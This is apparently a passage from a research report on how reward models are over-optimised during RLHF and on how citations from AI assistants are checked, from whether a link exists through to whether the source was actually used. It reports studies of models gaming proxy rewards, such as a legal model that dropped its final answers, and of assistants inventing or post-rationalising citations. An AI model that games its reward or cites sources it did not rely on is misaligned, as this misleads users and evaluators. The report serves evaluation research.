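where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K is larger than about ln(pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit and risks making the answers worse. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds about 2.3 to the sensible KL budget, which corresponds to sampling roughly ten times as many answers. The rule can't supply the budget itself, because nobody knows p for a real task.

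The data are stronger evidence that peak gains grow slowly with M than that they follow the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gains and ln M for 99.0%, compared with 57.1% for M itself. When the labels were noisy, ln M fitted that proxy slightly better than √(ln M) did. The gold measure was again a reward model, and Aouad and colleagues say that tests with human preferences are still needed.

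Another extension is to collect new labels during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, should raise the final gold score by b·d·ln k if a and b stay the same in every round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a small language model and a synthetic gold model. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models became more robust, an effect that the assumption of constant coefficients leaves out. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the labels from all previous rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones.

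A team comparing several proxies also needs the gold measure, because the proxies' own scores can rank them in the wrong order. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a best-of-n test with 1,000 prompts and n from 1 to 405. Of the three reward models tested, the standard one gave the highest scores to the answers it chose, but the gold model scored those answers lowest.

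### Watching a training run

During reinforcement learning, the team can compare how much the proxy and the gold measure have gained since the start. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an LLM judge's score as the true reward plus the judge's bias plus random noise. The noise averages out over many answers, so if both measures use the same scale and the gold measure is sound, any extra gain in the proxy must come from answers that exploit the judge's bias more. A growing gap is a warning, but the time to stop is when the gold score stops rising. In the best-of-n example, the gap was already 0.35 at n = 4, while the answers were still improving quickly.

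In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked both scores while training a model to answer medical questions. A cheap LLM judge set the reward by marking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one, whose marks gave the gold score, both marked the model's answers to a separate set of test questions. The stronger judge cost about twenty times as much, which made it too expensive to use for the reward. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

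Yang and colleagues look at whether the two curves move apart and ignore the size of the gap, because a 29-point gap could mean only that one judge is stricter. A fixed bias shifts a whole curve up or down, but it can't make one fall while the other rises. They admit that this method doesn't rule out a gold judge whose errors change as the model's style changes. Checking for such errors requires reading the answers on which the judges disagree. They also found that leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step reduced the decline. On the medical task, though, it barely changed the peak (31.5% at best), so saving the model from step 240 would have worked about as well.

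The rolling correlation between proxy and gold scores over the most recent hundred or so answers takes less work to compute if both scores are already in the training log. It is also easier to misread, because it can shrink while the answers are still improving, as it does among highly selected answers. It is noisy too. With 128 answers, correlations of 0.1 in either direction are common even when the two scores are unrelated. A falling correlation is a reason to have people check some answers, and the team should look at the average gold score before deciding anything.

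Both methods need a held-out evaluator, one that played no part in training the model or selecting its answers. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job of scoring text. Calling an evaluator a metric therefore doesn't make it held-out, and a team that starts using its evaluation metric as a reward needs a new metric for evaluation.

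*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) uses a panel of three leading models from different developers as its held-out evaluator. At each checkpoint, it takes the criteria that the training judge has newly marked as met and measures the share that all three panel models reject. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong judge, it was 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions, with no upward trend. The training score didn't help in deciding when to stop training, because in every run it peaked at or very near the last checkpoint, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

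The team also proposes a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the team compares the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more of the rubric the model has absorbed. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. That is promising, but each setup had only one training run.

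Even a strong held-out panel can miss a problem if it uses the same rubric as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when marking against the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate, and the rubric gave little weight to those faults. A held-out evaluator should therefore have its own instructions, and preferably its own criteria for a good answer.

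### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested several of these diagnostics on a model that they deliberately trained on a bad proxy. They rewarded Qwen3-8B, an open language model, for the number of citations and amount of legal jargon in its answers and for their length, but not for correctness. They tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, and instructed it to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

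| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citation patterns per answer | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Jargon terms per answer | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Responses that gave a yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Accuracy collapsed because the model almost stopped committing to answers. Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and prove that it is an optimal response to such a reward. The model loses nothing by leaving the answer out if it can earn just as much for citations, jargon and length without one.

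However, their experiment doesn't establish that the model learned to abstain, because the software cut off every response at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Average length reached about 250 tokens in the second half of training and exactly 256 at the end, so many responses may have been cut off before the final line. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet distinguish between the two explanations, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would help. In either case, the reward for length contributed to responses lacking the final line, which was the one the user needed.

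The 65.7% in the last row comes from only about 35 answered questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 79%. On a smaller test set of 84 questions, the trained model answered five and got one right. There are too few answers to tell whether the model could still reason about law after training. The study also covers only one training run of one model.

The rolling correlation between the proxy and correctness ended at −0.02, but it had hovered around zero for most of the run, so this proxy had hardly tracked correctness in the first place. The regret gap, the study's measure of the difference between proxy and gold gains, ended at about 1.1. It multiplies the gold gain by a conversion factor estimated from the first tenth of training, on the assumption that proxy and gold rise together during that time. That assumption failed, because between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy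 on the smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy rose.

The gold average fell by less than 0.07 during training, although the share of correct responses dropped by 43 percentage points. The measure gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so the fall in wrong answers offset most of the fall in correct ones. Before training, 50% of responses were correct and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were correct and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.035. Plotting the share of questions answered as a separate line would have revealed the problem at once. Sahoo and Shenk had designed another score to detect answers that merely looked lawyerly. It rose almost to its maximum and stayed there, because it depended mostly on length, which the reward also counted.

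Another check tests whether the model's citations are plausible. For a full reference, it requires the volume, page and year to fall within reasonable limits. For a case name alone, it requires only that each party's name have at least three characters, so "Tenant v. Landlord" would pass. All twelve case names extracted from the trained model's responses on the smaller test set passed. The most frequent, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. But an odd name doesn't prove that the model invented the case, since the extraction program keeps only one word for each party and turns *United States v. Scott* into "States v. Scott". Another shortened name probably referred correctly to *International Shoe v. Washington*. To find out whether any of these cases exists, someone has to look up the full reference in a case-law database.

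## Checking citations, from existence to support

A case-law database could show whether *Boxx v. Long* exists, but not whether the judgment supports what the model said about it. Checks on citations range from counting links to finding out whether the model used the source it cited, which an outsider often can't do. The table applies six of these checks to an invented answer in which the tenants' assistant makes ten claims about eviction and deposits, each with at most one citation.

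| Test | What the checker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Looks for a citation after each claim | 9 of 10 claims (90%) |
| Existence | Opens the link or looks up the work | 8 of 9 citations (89%) |
| Details | Compares the stated title, author and date with the work | 8 of 8 works |
| Support | Reads the cited passage against the claim | 5 of 10 claims (50%) |
| Truth | Checks the source and the claim against other evidence | 4 of 10 claims (40%) |
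| Reliance | Finds out whether the source affected what the model wrote | Unknown without access to the system |

One claim has no citation, and one link leads to an error page. Three links lead to real pages that don't support the claim. Five pages do support their claims, but one of them is an old guide with the wrong notice period, which the assistant has repeated. The same answer therefore scores 90% for claims with a citation, 89% for links that work, 50% for claims their sources support, and 40% for claims that are both supported and correct.

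All four figures are accurate, and a company could use any of them in its publicity. The 89% is a share of citations, while the others are shares of claims. Other denominators give different percentages. Five of the eight working links (63%) support their claim, and four of the five supported claims (80%) are true. An audit should therefore publish the counts as well as the percentages. The 40% covers only the four claims that are both supported and true. Some of the five unsupported claims may also be true, but the tenant can't confirm them from the links.

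Checks of presence, existence and details test only a citation's form. They can reveal a definite fault, such as a dead link, but passing them is little evidence that the citation is good. The table orders the checks more by increasing effort than by strict logic. A reference with the wrong year may still lead to a passage that supports the claim, and a model may rely heavily on a source that is wrong.

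### Whether there is a source at all

A short program can run the presence test by looking for a link or a bracketed number after each sentence, but any link or bracketed number will pass. An answer can also have many citations and none for the claim that matters. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, give the example of a user asking how long a character called Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has two citations on the word "novel" and three on the book's title, which the user had already supplied, but none on "three months", the only thing the user asked about.

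To check that a cited work exists, a program opens its link or looks it up in a catalogue. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could trace a quotation to its source. It published the results that March in *Columbia Journalism Review* as "AI Search Has a Citation Problem". The researchers took ten articles from each of twenty publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article. The resulting 1,600 queries asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. The excerpts were easy to trace, since a Google search for any of them returned the original article among the first three results.

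The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Across Grok 3's 200 queries, 154 citations led to error pages, and it often invented the link even when it had identified the right article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free ones, but a ranking based only on correct answers would have hidden that they also got more wrong, mainly because they tended to give a definite answer where they could have declined.

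These percentages don't apply to ordinary use. Each query ran only once, few users would set such a task, and some of the publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers. The test also checks whether a citation exists and has the right details, but not whether the source supports the claim, because every excerpt came from the article the tool had to find.

An automatic existence check produces both false passes and false failures. Grok 2 often linked to a publisher's homepage, which would pass a check that only tests whether the page loads. A paywall or a site that blocks automated requests can make a real page look missing, so a person should review the failures before anyone labels them fabricated.

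The existence test also reveals very little about a RAG system that can cite only the documents its search has returned. Wallat and colleagues gave a model five documents per question and found no citations to any other document. A perfect score in this setting reflects the design of the software more than the quality of the answers.

### Whether the details match

The details test compares the title, authors, date and publisher in a citation with those of the work itself. It catches inaccurate references that resemble a real work closely enough for a search engine to find that work. In a statement to Fortune (2026), NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, suggested that such references may arise when an author gives a language model a partial description of a paper and asks for a formatted reference. According to the same article, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found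 fifty invented citations in papers under review for another AI conference, ICLR. Peer reviewers had missed them, and ICLR has since hired GPTZero to check references.

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, with 45 citations. GPTZero found that only five of them pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 had a paraphrased title or invented components but still corresponded to a real source, and the remaining 12 were too vague or flawed to tell whether they did. All 45 would pass a test that only checks whether citations are present. At least 33 (73%) correspond to a real work, but only five (11%) have the right details.

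GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but The Decoder reports in *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* that the Financial Times verified the errors. The article also says that KPMG's report made false claims about AI use at the bank UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London, all of which disputed them. Comparing titles and dates could not have exposed those claims.

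According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), GPTZero published its investigation on 12 June 2026, more than seven months after the report came out, and nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used, if any, or how much it contributed. KPMG has since removed the report, according to the accounting news site Going Concern. Checking three of the 45 citations at random would almost certainly have exposed the problem, since the chance of all three being accurate was less than one in a thousand.

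Chatbots have also done badly when asked for references directly. In February 2025 Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and published their audit in BMJ Open in April 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that the references had a median completeness score of 40% and that no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. The researchers say chatbots do not consult live data by default, so the result may not apply to assistants that search before they answer.

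A reference can be correct in every detail and still be irrelevant. The tenants' assistant cited a page about deposits to support a claim about a notice period, and gave the page's correct title, address and date. Some mismatches, however, do the reader no harm. The Tow Center found tools linking to copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL, which takes credit and visitors from the publisher, but the reader may get exactly the same text.

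### Whether the passage supports the claim

To test support, someone reads the cited passage and decides whether it backs the claim. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark, ALCE, that automates this step. (This is Tianyu Gao of Princeton, not the Leo Gao who measured over-optimisation at OpenAI.) A system receives a question and a large collection of passages, each about 100 words long, and must cite them in its answer. The benchmark treats each sentence of the answer as one statement, or each item if the answer is a list.

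An entailment model, a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then takes the passages and the statement as input. The function φ(passages, statement) equals 1 if the model judges that the statement follows from the passages, and 0 otherwise. Let s be a statement and C the set of passages it cites.

**Citation recall** for s is 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1, with the passages in C joined into one text, and 0 otherwise. The answer's citation recall is the average over its statements.

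**Citation precision** is a score for each citation c in C. It is 0 if the recall of s is 0. If the recall is 1, c scores 1 unless it is irrelevant, which means that both

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

ALCE penalises a citation when the cited passage doesn't support the statement alone and the other cited passages support it without that passage. The answer's citation precision is the average of its citations' scores. ALCE doesn't penalise a second source that fully supports the statement, because human writers often add one for an important claim.

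The invented answer about eviction has a citation recall of 5/10, or 50%, and a citation precision of 5/9, or about 56%. Citation recall covers only the statements an answer makes, so an answer consisting of one trivial, well-supported sentence scores 100%, whatever it leaves out. The name can mislead, because "recall" usually means the share of all relevant items that a system finds.

Gao and colleagues found that the automatic verdicts matched those of human judges 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Much of the disagreement over precision comes from passages that support only part of a statement.

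### Partial support

Suppose an assistant writes, "Your landlord must protect your deposit within 30 days and tell you which scheme holds it". One page confirms both halves of the statement, and a second confirms only the 30 days. If the assistant cites both pages, ALCE counts the second as irrelevant, because it doesn't support the whole statement alone and the first page makes it unnecessary. If the assistant cites only the second page, both scores are 0, as they would be for an unrelated page. But if each page confirms a different half and the assistant cites both, both pages get full credit, because the statement needs them both.

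Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the first of these verdicts is unfair. Human judges accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE flagged as irrelevant. The judges could answer "partially supports", whereas the entailment model could answer only yes or no. The team also asked ChatGPT for the intermediate verdict, with poor results, though that was in 2023.

A checker that gives a score instead of a yes or no might handle partial support better, since it could score it somewhere in the middle. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) tested seven such checkers on 12,681 pairs of a statement and a citation. Human assessors had labelled 6,616 of the citations as giving full support, 1,445 partial support and 4,620 no support.

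The figures below are for AutoAIS and BERTScore, the two checkers with the best overall results. AutoAIS is an entailment model of the kind ALCE uses, and BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Each figure is the percentage chance that the checker gives the higher score to the better-supported of two randomly chosen pairs, so guessing would give 50.

| Checker | Full against none | Full against partial | Partial against none |
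|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS | 92.7 | 82.3 | 74.2 |
| BERTScore | 91.9 | 75.9 | 79.9 |

Both checkers separate full support from none quite well but are much worse at telling partial support from either. Their weaknesses differ, probably because they measure different things. A partially supporting passage shares a lot of content with the statement, which raises its similarity, but the whole statement doesn't follow from it. Changing the pass mark can't fix this, because where the scores for partial support overlap with the other two, a stricter mark rejects more good citations and a looser one accepts more bad ones.

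The test may have made the checkers look somewhat worse than they are. Most of the cited web pages were too long for the checkers, so Zhang and colleagues cut the pages into chunks of up to 150 words and used word overlap to find the chunk containing the evidence assessors had marked. This matching probably gave some chunks the wrong label.

Splitting a sentence into single claims before checking it removes many of these cases. In the deposit example, the second page would then fully support the claim about 30 days and give no support to the claim about the scheme. Splitting sentences also causes errors, which belong in a discussion of scoring individual claims.

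The treatment of doubtful citations can also change which system looks best. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports precision under ALCE's rule and under a revised rule. In one set of seven models, gpt-3.5-turbo had the lowest precision under ALCE's rule, at 39.5%, but ranked fourth under the revised rule, at 72.3%. Its citation recall barely differed, at 23.7% and 26.1%. Anyone comparing precision figures from two studies needs to check that both used the same rule.

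### Raising the support score without better answers

A system can get an almost perfect support score by copying its sources. Gao and colleagues answered each question with the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, this method scored 98.7% for both citation recall and citation precision, while ChatGPT's recall was 73.6%. ALCE also measures correctness by checking whether the expected short answers appear in the text, and here copying scored 18.9% and ChatGPT 40.4%. ALCE's fluency score didn't penalise copying, and the copied sentences scored slightly higher than ChatGPT's answers.

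The Princeton team presents this result as evidence that ALCE resists shortcuts. That interpretation is fair as long as people read the correctness score alongside the citation scores, because the citation scores alone would have ranked the copied sentences higher.

The opposite also occurred on ELI5, a set of "why" and "how" questions from Reddit, where the more correct answers had far worse citations. ChatGPT scored 18.6% for correctness when it answered from memory and 12.0% when it had passages to read. When the software searched for matching passages afterwards and attached them to the answers from memory, citation recall was 15.5%, against 51.1% for the answers written from passages.

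ALCE also provides a small example of over-optimisation pressure. It used automatic citation recall as the proxy for choosing the best of four answers, and human judges then rated citation recall on a sample of the answers.

| | Automatic recall | Human-judged recall |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA, one answer | 75.3 | 74.7 |
| ASQA, best of four | 83.9 | 79.3 |
| ELI5, one answer | 52.8 | 50.8 |
| ELI5, best of four | 63.0 | 59.7 |

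The automatic score was within two points of the human score without selection, but it overstated the improvement from selection. The real gain was a little over half the apparent gain on ASQA and almost nine-tenths of it on ELI5. Citations still improved, so selecting among four samples hadn't pushed the proxy past its useful range, though the human sample was small and these fractions are rough. Correctness didn't improve on either dataset.

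### Whether the claim is true

A support test assumes the source is correct. In the invented answer, the guide with the wrong notice period passes this test and every earlier one. To test whether the claim is true, the housing lawyer would have to look up the current law herself, which takes much more work than reading a passage. Where she can't check every claim, she can ask who wrote the source, when, and whether they had any reason to be accurate. A reliable publisher makes an error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

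Before KPMG withdrew its report, an assistant could have misled readers by citing it for its claims about UBS, even with the correct title and date. The report existed and its text backed the claims. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, quoted in The Decoder, warns of "secondary hallucinations", in which people and AI systems reuse errors from reports that seem highly credible. A check of whether a claim is true can fail in the same way if the checker accepts a second source that copied the first. The checker needs evidence with a separate origin, such as the statute, the original data or the organisation concerned.

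The BMJ Open audit tested the answers as well as their references. Two experts rated 49.6% of the responses problematic, including the 19.6% they rated highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. The researchers chose topics that attract misinformation, so the 49.6% figure isn't an error rate for health questions in general. But the experts could identify faults in the answers that checking the reference lists would not have revealed.

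Testing only whether claims are true can overrate an answer's citations, because a true claim may have a useless citation. An evaluator who wants to know whether readers can verify the answer therefore has to record truth and support separately. Factual precision, a common metric, is the share of an answer's claims that a body of evidence supports, regardless of what the answer itself cites.

### Whether the model used the source

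Suppose the assistant learned the deposit rule in training, writes it from memory and then cites a page that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the page played no part in producing the claim. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. This report's term for the causal condition is reliance.

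Some systems fail the condition by design, because they search for sources only after the model has written its answer. In other systems, the text looks the same whether or not the model used the cited page, so an evaluator has to change the sources and check whether the answer changes.

Wallat and colleagues did this with Command-R+, a model Cohere trained for RAG. They gave it real questions, each with five retrieved passages, and collected the phrases for which it cited a source, such as "Carl Weathers" in answer to who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. They then added each phrase to a document that didn't support the claim and ran the question again. In one case they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited the address alongside two of its earlier sources.

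| Document that received the phrase | Cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 116 of 936 (12%) |
| Relevant document the model hadn't cited | 273 of 476 (57%) |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 290 of 525 (55%) |

The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the share of doctored documents that the model cited in the worst of three conditions. It isn't an estimate for citations in normal use. The documents were also designed to mislead, since they contained the right words but not the claim.

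The result is strong evidence that Command-R+ sometimes chose citations by matching words, but weaker evidence about reliance, because the doctored documents didn't support the claim and a good support test would reject them too. Concluding that the model's *correct* citations were also post-rationalised requires assuming that it chose them in the same way. A relevant document with the right name at the end might also look like weak support to a human reader. To check this, the team gave the model only the doctored document. It produced the phrase in 14–21% of cases, compared with roughly 30–40% when given documents it had originally cited. So most of the doctored documents probably weren't enough to answer the question, though the low figure for the original documents shows how unstable the answers were.

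Because of that instability, an evaluator who alters a source and sees a new answer could mistake ordinary variation for reliance. In about a third of the cases, the original phrase disappeared from the answer after the team had only added or doctored a document. Running the same question several times with unchanged sources shows how much variation to expect.

One reasonable objection to requiring reliance is that a tenant who opens the link and finds the notice period there is equally well served whether the assistant read the page before or after writing the claim. Lawyers often remember a rule first and look up the authority afterwards, and this doesn't make their advice worse. When judging a single answer that somebody will check, it is enough that the source supports the claim and the claim is true.

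Whether an assistant relied on the page it cites matters more when nobody opens the link. Readers who trust a claim because it cites a government site assume that the claim came from that site. If the law changes and the team replaces the old page with a corrected one, an assistant that answers from memory may keep giving the old notice period while citing the new page. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test how misleading citations affect users' trust.

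They suggest that a model should list its own memory as the source when it answers from memory. That would help a reader decide which claims to look up. But ALCE would give every such claim a citation recall of 0, so a team that rewards citation recall would train its assistant to find a link instead.

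## Why unsupported citations are produced and rewarded

An assistant may cite the wrong page because it can't find the right one, or because its training favoured answers that look sourced. If the tenants' assistant can't find the page on notice periods, the team should improve the search program. If training has taught it to put a link after every claim, better search will help only when a source exists, so the team also has to change what it rewards.

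Both causes can operate at once, which makes them hard to separate in real products. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues (2025) in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17–33% of the time, even though they searched for sources before answering. The tools may have retrieved the wrong cases, or answered confidently regardless of what they retrieved.

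Naboulsi tried to separate the explanations by asking models for three kinds of reference: ones they could probably recall, ones they probably couldn't, and ones that don't exist. The models had no search tool, so the study covers invented references but not real pages cited for claims they don't support.

### An experiment on invented references

The study used 900 questions, 300 of each kind, divided equally between US federal case law, academic research and medicine. The known academic works had at least 1,000 citations each, while the obscure ones had between 2 and 49. The unanswerable questions were about works that don't exist. To check this, Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and discarded any question that too closely resembled a real work. The hypotheses and analysis plan were public before any model was given a question, which makes it harder to choose a favourable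 analysis afterwards.

Twelve checkpoints answered the questions, four from each of three open-weight models (two sizes of Tülu 3, and OLMo 2). The first was the base model, which had only learned to continue text. The second was saved after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and the third after preference training. The fourth was the final release, whose training included reinforcement learning in the case of Tülu 3.

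Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

- the question alone
- a request for at least two academic citations
- a request for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs, with no mention of sources
- a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation

This produced 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricating if at least one of its references was invented, and as honest if it had no references.

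### More fabrication after training

On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers containing fabrications rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning. The odds of fabrication were 10 times those of the base models after that stage and 17 times after each later stage. The simplest version of the reward explanation does not easily explain this, because supervised fine-tuning gives no reward. However, whoever chose the example answers may have preferred ones that looked sourced.

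Only 5% of the OLMo base model's answers contained a reference, compared with 76% for the final release. The base models had few chances to invent citations, so their low rate doesn't show that they were careful.

Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on obscure works, where the honest answer would be that the model couldn't recall the reference. The data did not support this. With each stage of training, the odds of fabrication grew by a factor only 1.09 times as large for obscure works as for known ones, and the 95% confidence interval (0.98 to 1.21) included 1, or no difference. But the study used only 12 of the 23 planned checkpoints, which gave it a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Naboulsi then added three of the missing checkpoints, following a rule set before collecting their answers, which raised that chance to 83%. The ratio fell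 to 0.93, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.01.

This is fairly good evidence that fabrication doesn't concentrate on obscure works, but it weakens the reward explanation less than it might seem. An evaluator who likes to see references and never checks them will reward an invented reference to a famous case as much as one to an obscure case, which could easily increase fabrication on every kind of question.

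Lack of knowledge also seems to play some part. The study's coefficients imply that, at the final stage, the odds of fabrication on academic questions were about 1.7 times as high for obscure works as for known ones, and about 2.3 times as high when no such work existed. Fabrication also rose steeply on known works, but lack of knowledge could partly explain that too, since a small model may not retain the details of a paper with 1,000 citations.

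In another experiment, Naboulsi looked for signs of fabrication inside the smaller Tülu 3 model by training simple classifiers on its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance at telling invented references from real ones. One trained on references from other questions scored the invented reference higher in 89% of pairs. A rough measure of each question's difficulty reached only 52%, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the result. The activations contain information that separates the two kinds of reference, but this doesn't show that the model knows it is inventing anything. Naboulsi had planned to use a 70-billion-parameter model for the main test but couldn't afford to run it.

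### The effect of asking for citations

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. These are the estimated shares of fabricating answers:

| Checkpoints | Question alone | Request for two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Three original base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Nine original post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| All four base models | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| All eleven post-trained models | 35.2% | 74.9% |

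In the original twelve checkpoints, asking for citations changed the post-trained models' rate by 47.8 percentage points more than the base models' rate. In all fifteen, the difference was 41.5 points. The original base models mostly didn't cite at all when asked. The fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained one, and its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% for reasons Naboulsi couldn't identify. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise in post-trained models than for the fall in base models.

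A request for citations may also produce a longer answer, with more room for invented references, but length alone can't account for the effect. Post-trained models fabricated in 73.8% of answers to the citation prompt, compared with 45.5% of answers to the three-paragraph prompt, which was used to test the effect of length.

The number of references accounts for more of the difference between base and post-trained models. If each reference had a 50% chance of being invented, independently of the others, an answer with one reference would have a 50% chance of containing an invented reference, and an answer with two would have a 75% chance, although the model would be no more likely to invent any particular reference. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of references in the fifteen-checkpoint data, the odds ratio between base and post-trained models fell from 6.75 to 2.28, so something besides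 the count seems to contribute. But the adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of the count from the rest, because the request itself changes how many references a model gives.

Telling the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation reduced the share of answers with any reference from 68% to 32% across the twelve checkpoints. Developers can easily add such a line to a prompt, but it helped some models far more than others.

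### How accurate the fabrication rates are

A program first looked up each reference in several databases. An LLM judge with web search then reviewed those the program couldn't confirm. Naboulsi labelled 150 references by hand without seeing the verdicts. The automatic process found 78% of the references Naboulsi labelled as invented, and 78% of those it called invented had that label. Nobody else labelled any references, so it is unknown how often a second person would have disagreed.

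Eight of twenty references that the database check had confirmed turned out to be invented. Naboulsi therefore sent 6,852 confirmed references to the judge, which rejected 1,836 of them. The results above include this correction, and their direction is more trustworthy than their size. Without the correction, the 47.8-point difference falls to 33.5, the 41.5-point difference to 28.9, and the gap between the citation and length prompts from 28.4 points to 12.6.

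The judge's verdicts also shifted during the study. It marked 37% of the first 16,500 references as invented, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest, although the mix of questions hardly changed. Tests found no clear sign that this shift affected the comparison between training stages or between the citation and length prompts. The judge often stopped after one search when checking legal references. One search may confirm that a case name exists without confirming the rest of the reference, so some invented legal references probably passed.

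### What a careless evaluator would prefer

Naboulsi built a simple preference model to test whether an evaluator who doesn't check sources would favour the post-trained models. Its only inputs were four features of an answer: the number of references, whether they followed a standard format, and how plausible the authors' names and the publications looked. It had no information about whether the works existed. Naboulsi trained it on Tülu 3 answers, half of them from post-trained models, and then used it to compare 3,600 pairs of answers from the OLMo base model and the final release.

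The preference model chose the final release in 85.8% of pairs. When the two answers had the same number of references, the figure fell to 51.6%, close to chance. The answers differed enough for the model to choose in only 48 of those 904 pairs, and it chose the final release in 38. Its preference therefore came almost entirely from the number of references. The study gives little support to the idea that well-formatted, scholarly-looking references win approval by themselves.

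This experiment shows that a plausible reward could favour models that fabricate more. It doesn't show that people have this preference, since no reader chose between the answers, or that developers used such a reward. Wen and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence about people. Naboulsi cites them for the finding that models trained on human feedback can learn to mislead their evaluators without anyone intending it, though this finding isn't specifically about citations.

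### The experiment that would decide

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, because ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results. Post-trained models have learned to do what users ask. If a user asks for two references and the model can't look any up, it can comply only by recalling or inventing them. It would do this even if no evaluator had ever preferred answers with references. The length prompt rules out length as an explanation, but not compliance.

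To decide between the explanations, a team would have to vary the reward during training. It could train three copies of a model from the same checkpoint, on the same questions and with the same rewards for following other instructions. The first copy would earn a reward for every reference, the second only for references that a checker had confirmed, and the third for none. If fabrication rose only in the first copy, rewarding every reference would be a cause. If it rose equally in all three, compliance or some other shared part of the training would be a better explanation. The team would need several runs of each kind because reinforcement learning results can vary between runs.

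### How a citation reward works

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) ran a roughly similar comparison for a different purpose in *DR Tulu*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. Most of the model's reward came from an LLM judge, which scored each report against criteria written for the question it answered. A smaller part of the reward was for citations.

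The search tools give every passage an identifier, and the model attaches identifiers to its claims. The citation reward is then computed as follows:

1. The software extracts the claims from the answer, with the identifiers that each claim cites.
2. It calculates R, the share of cited identifiers that belong to passages the search really returned. R is 0 if the answer cites nothing.
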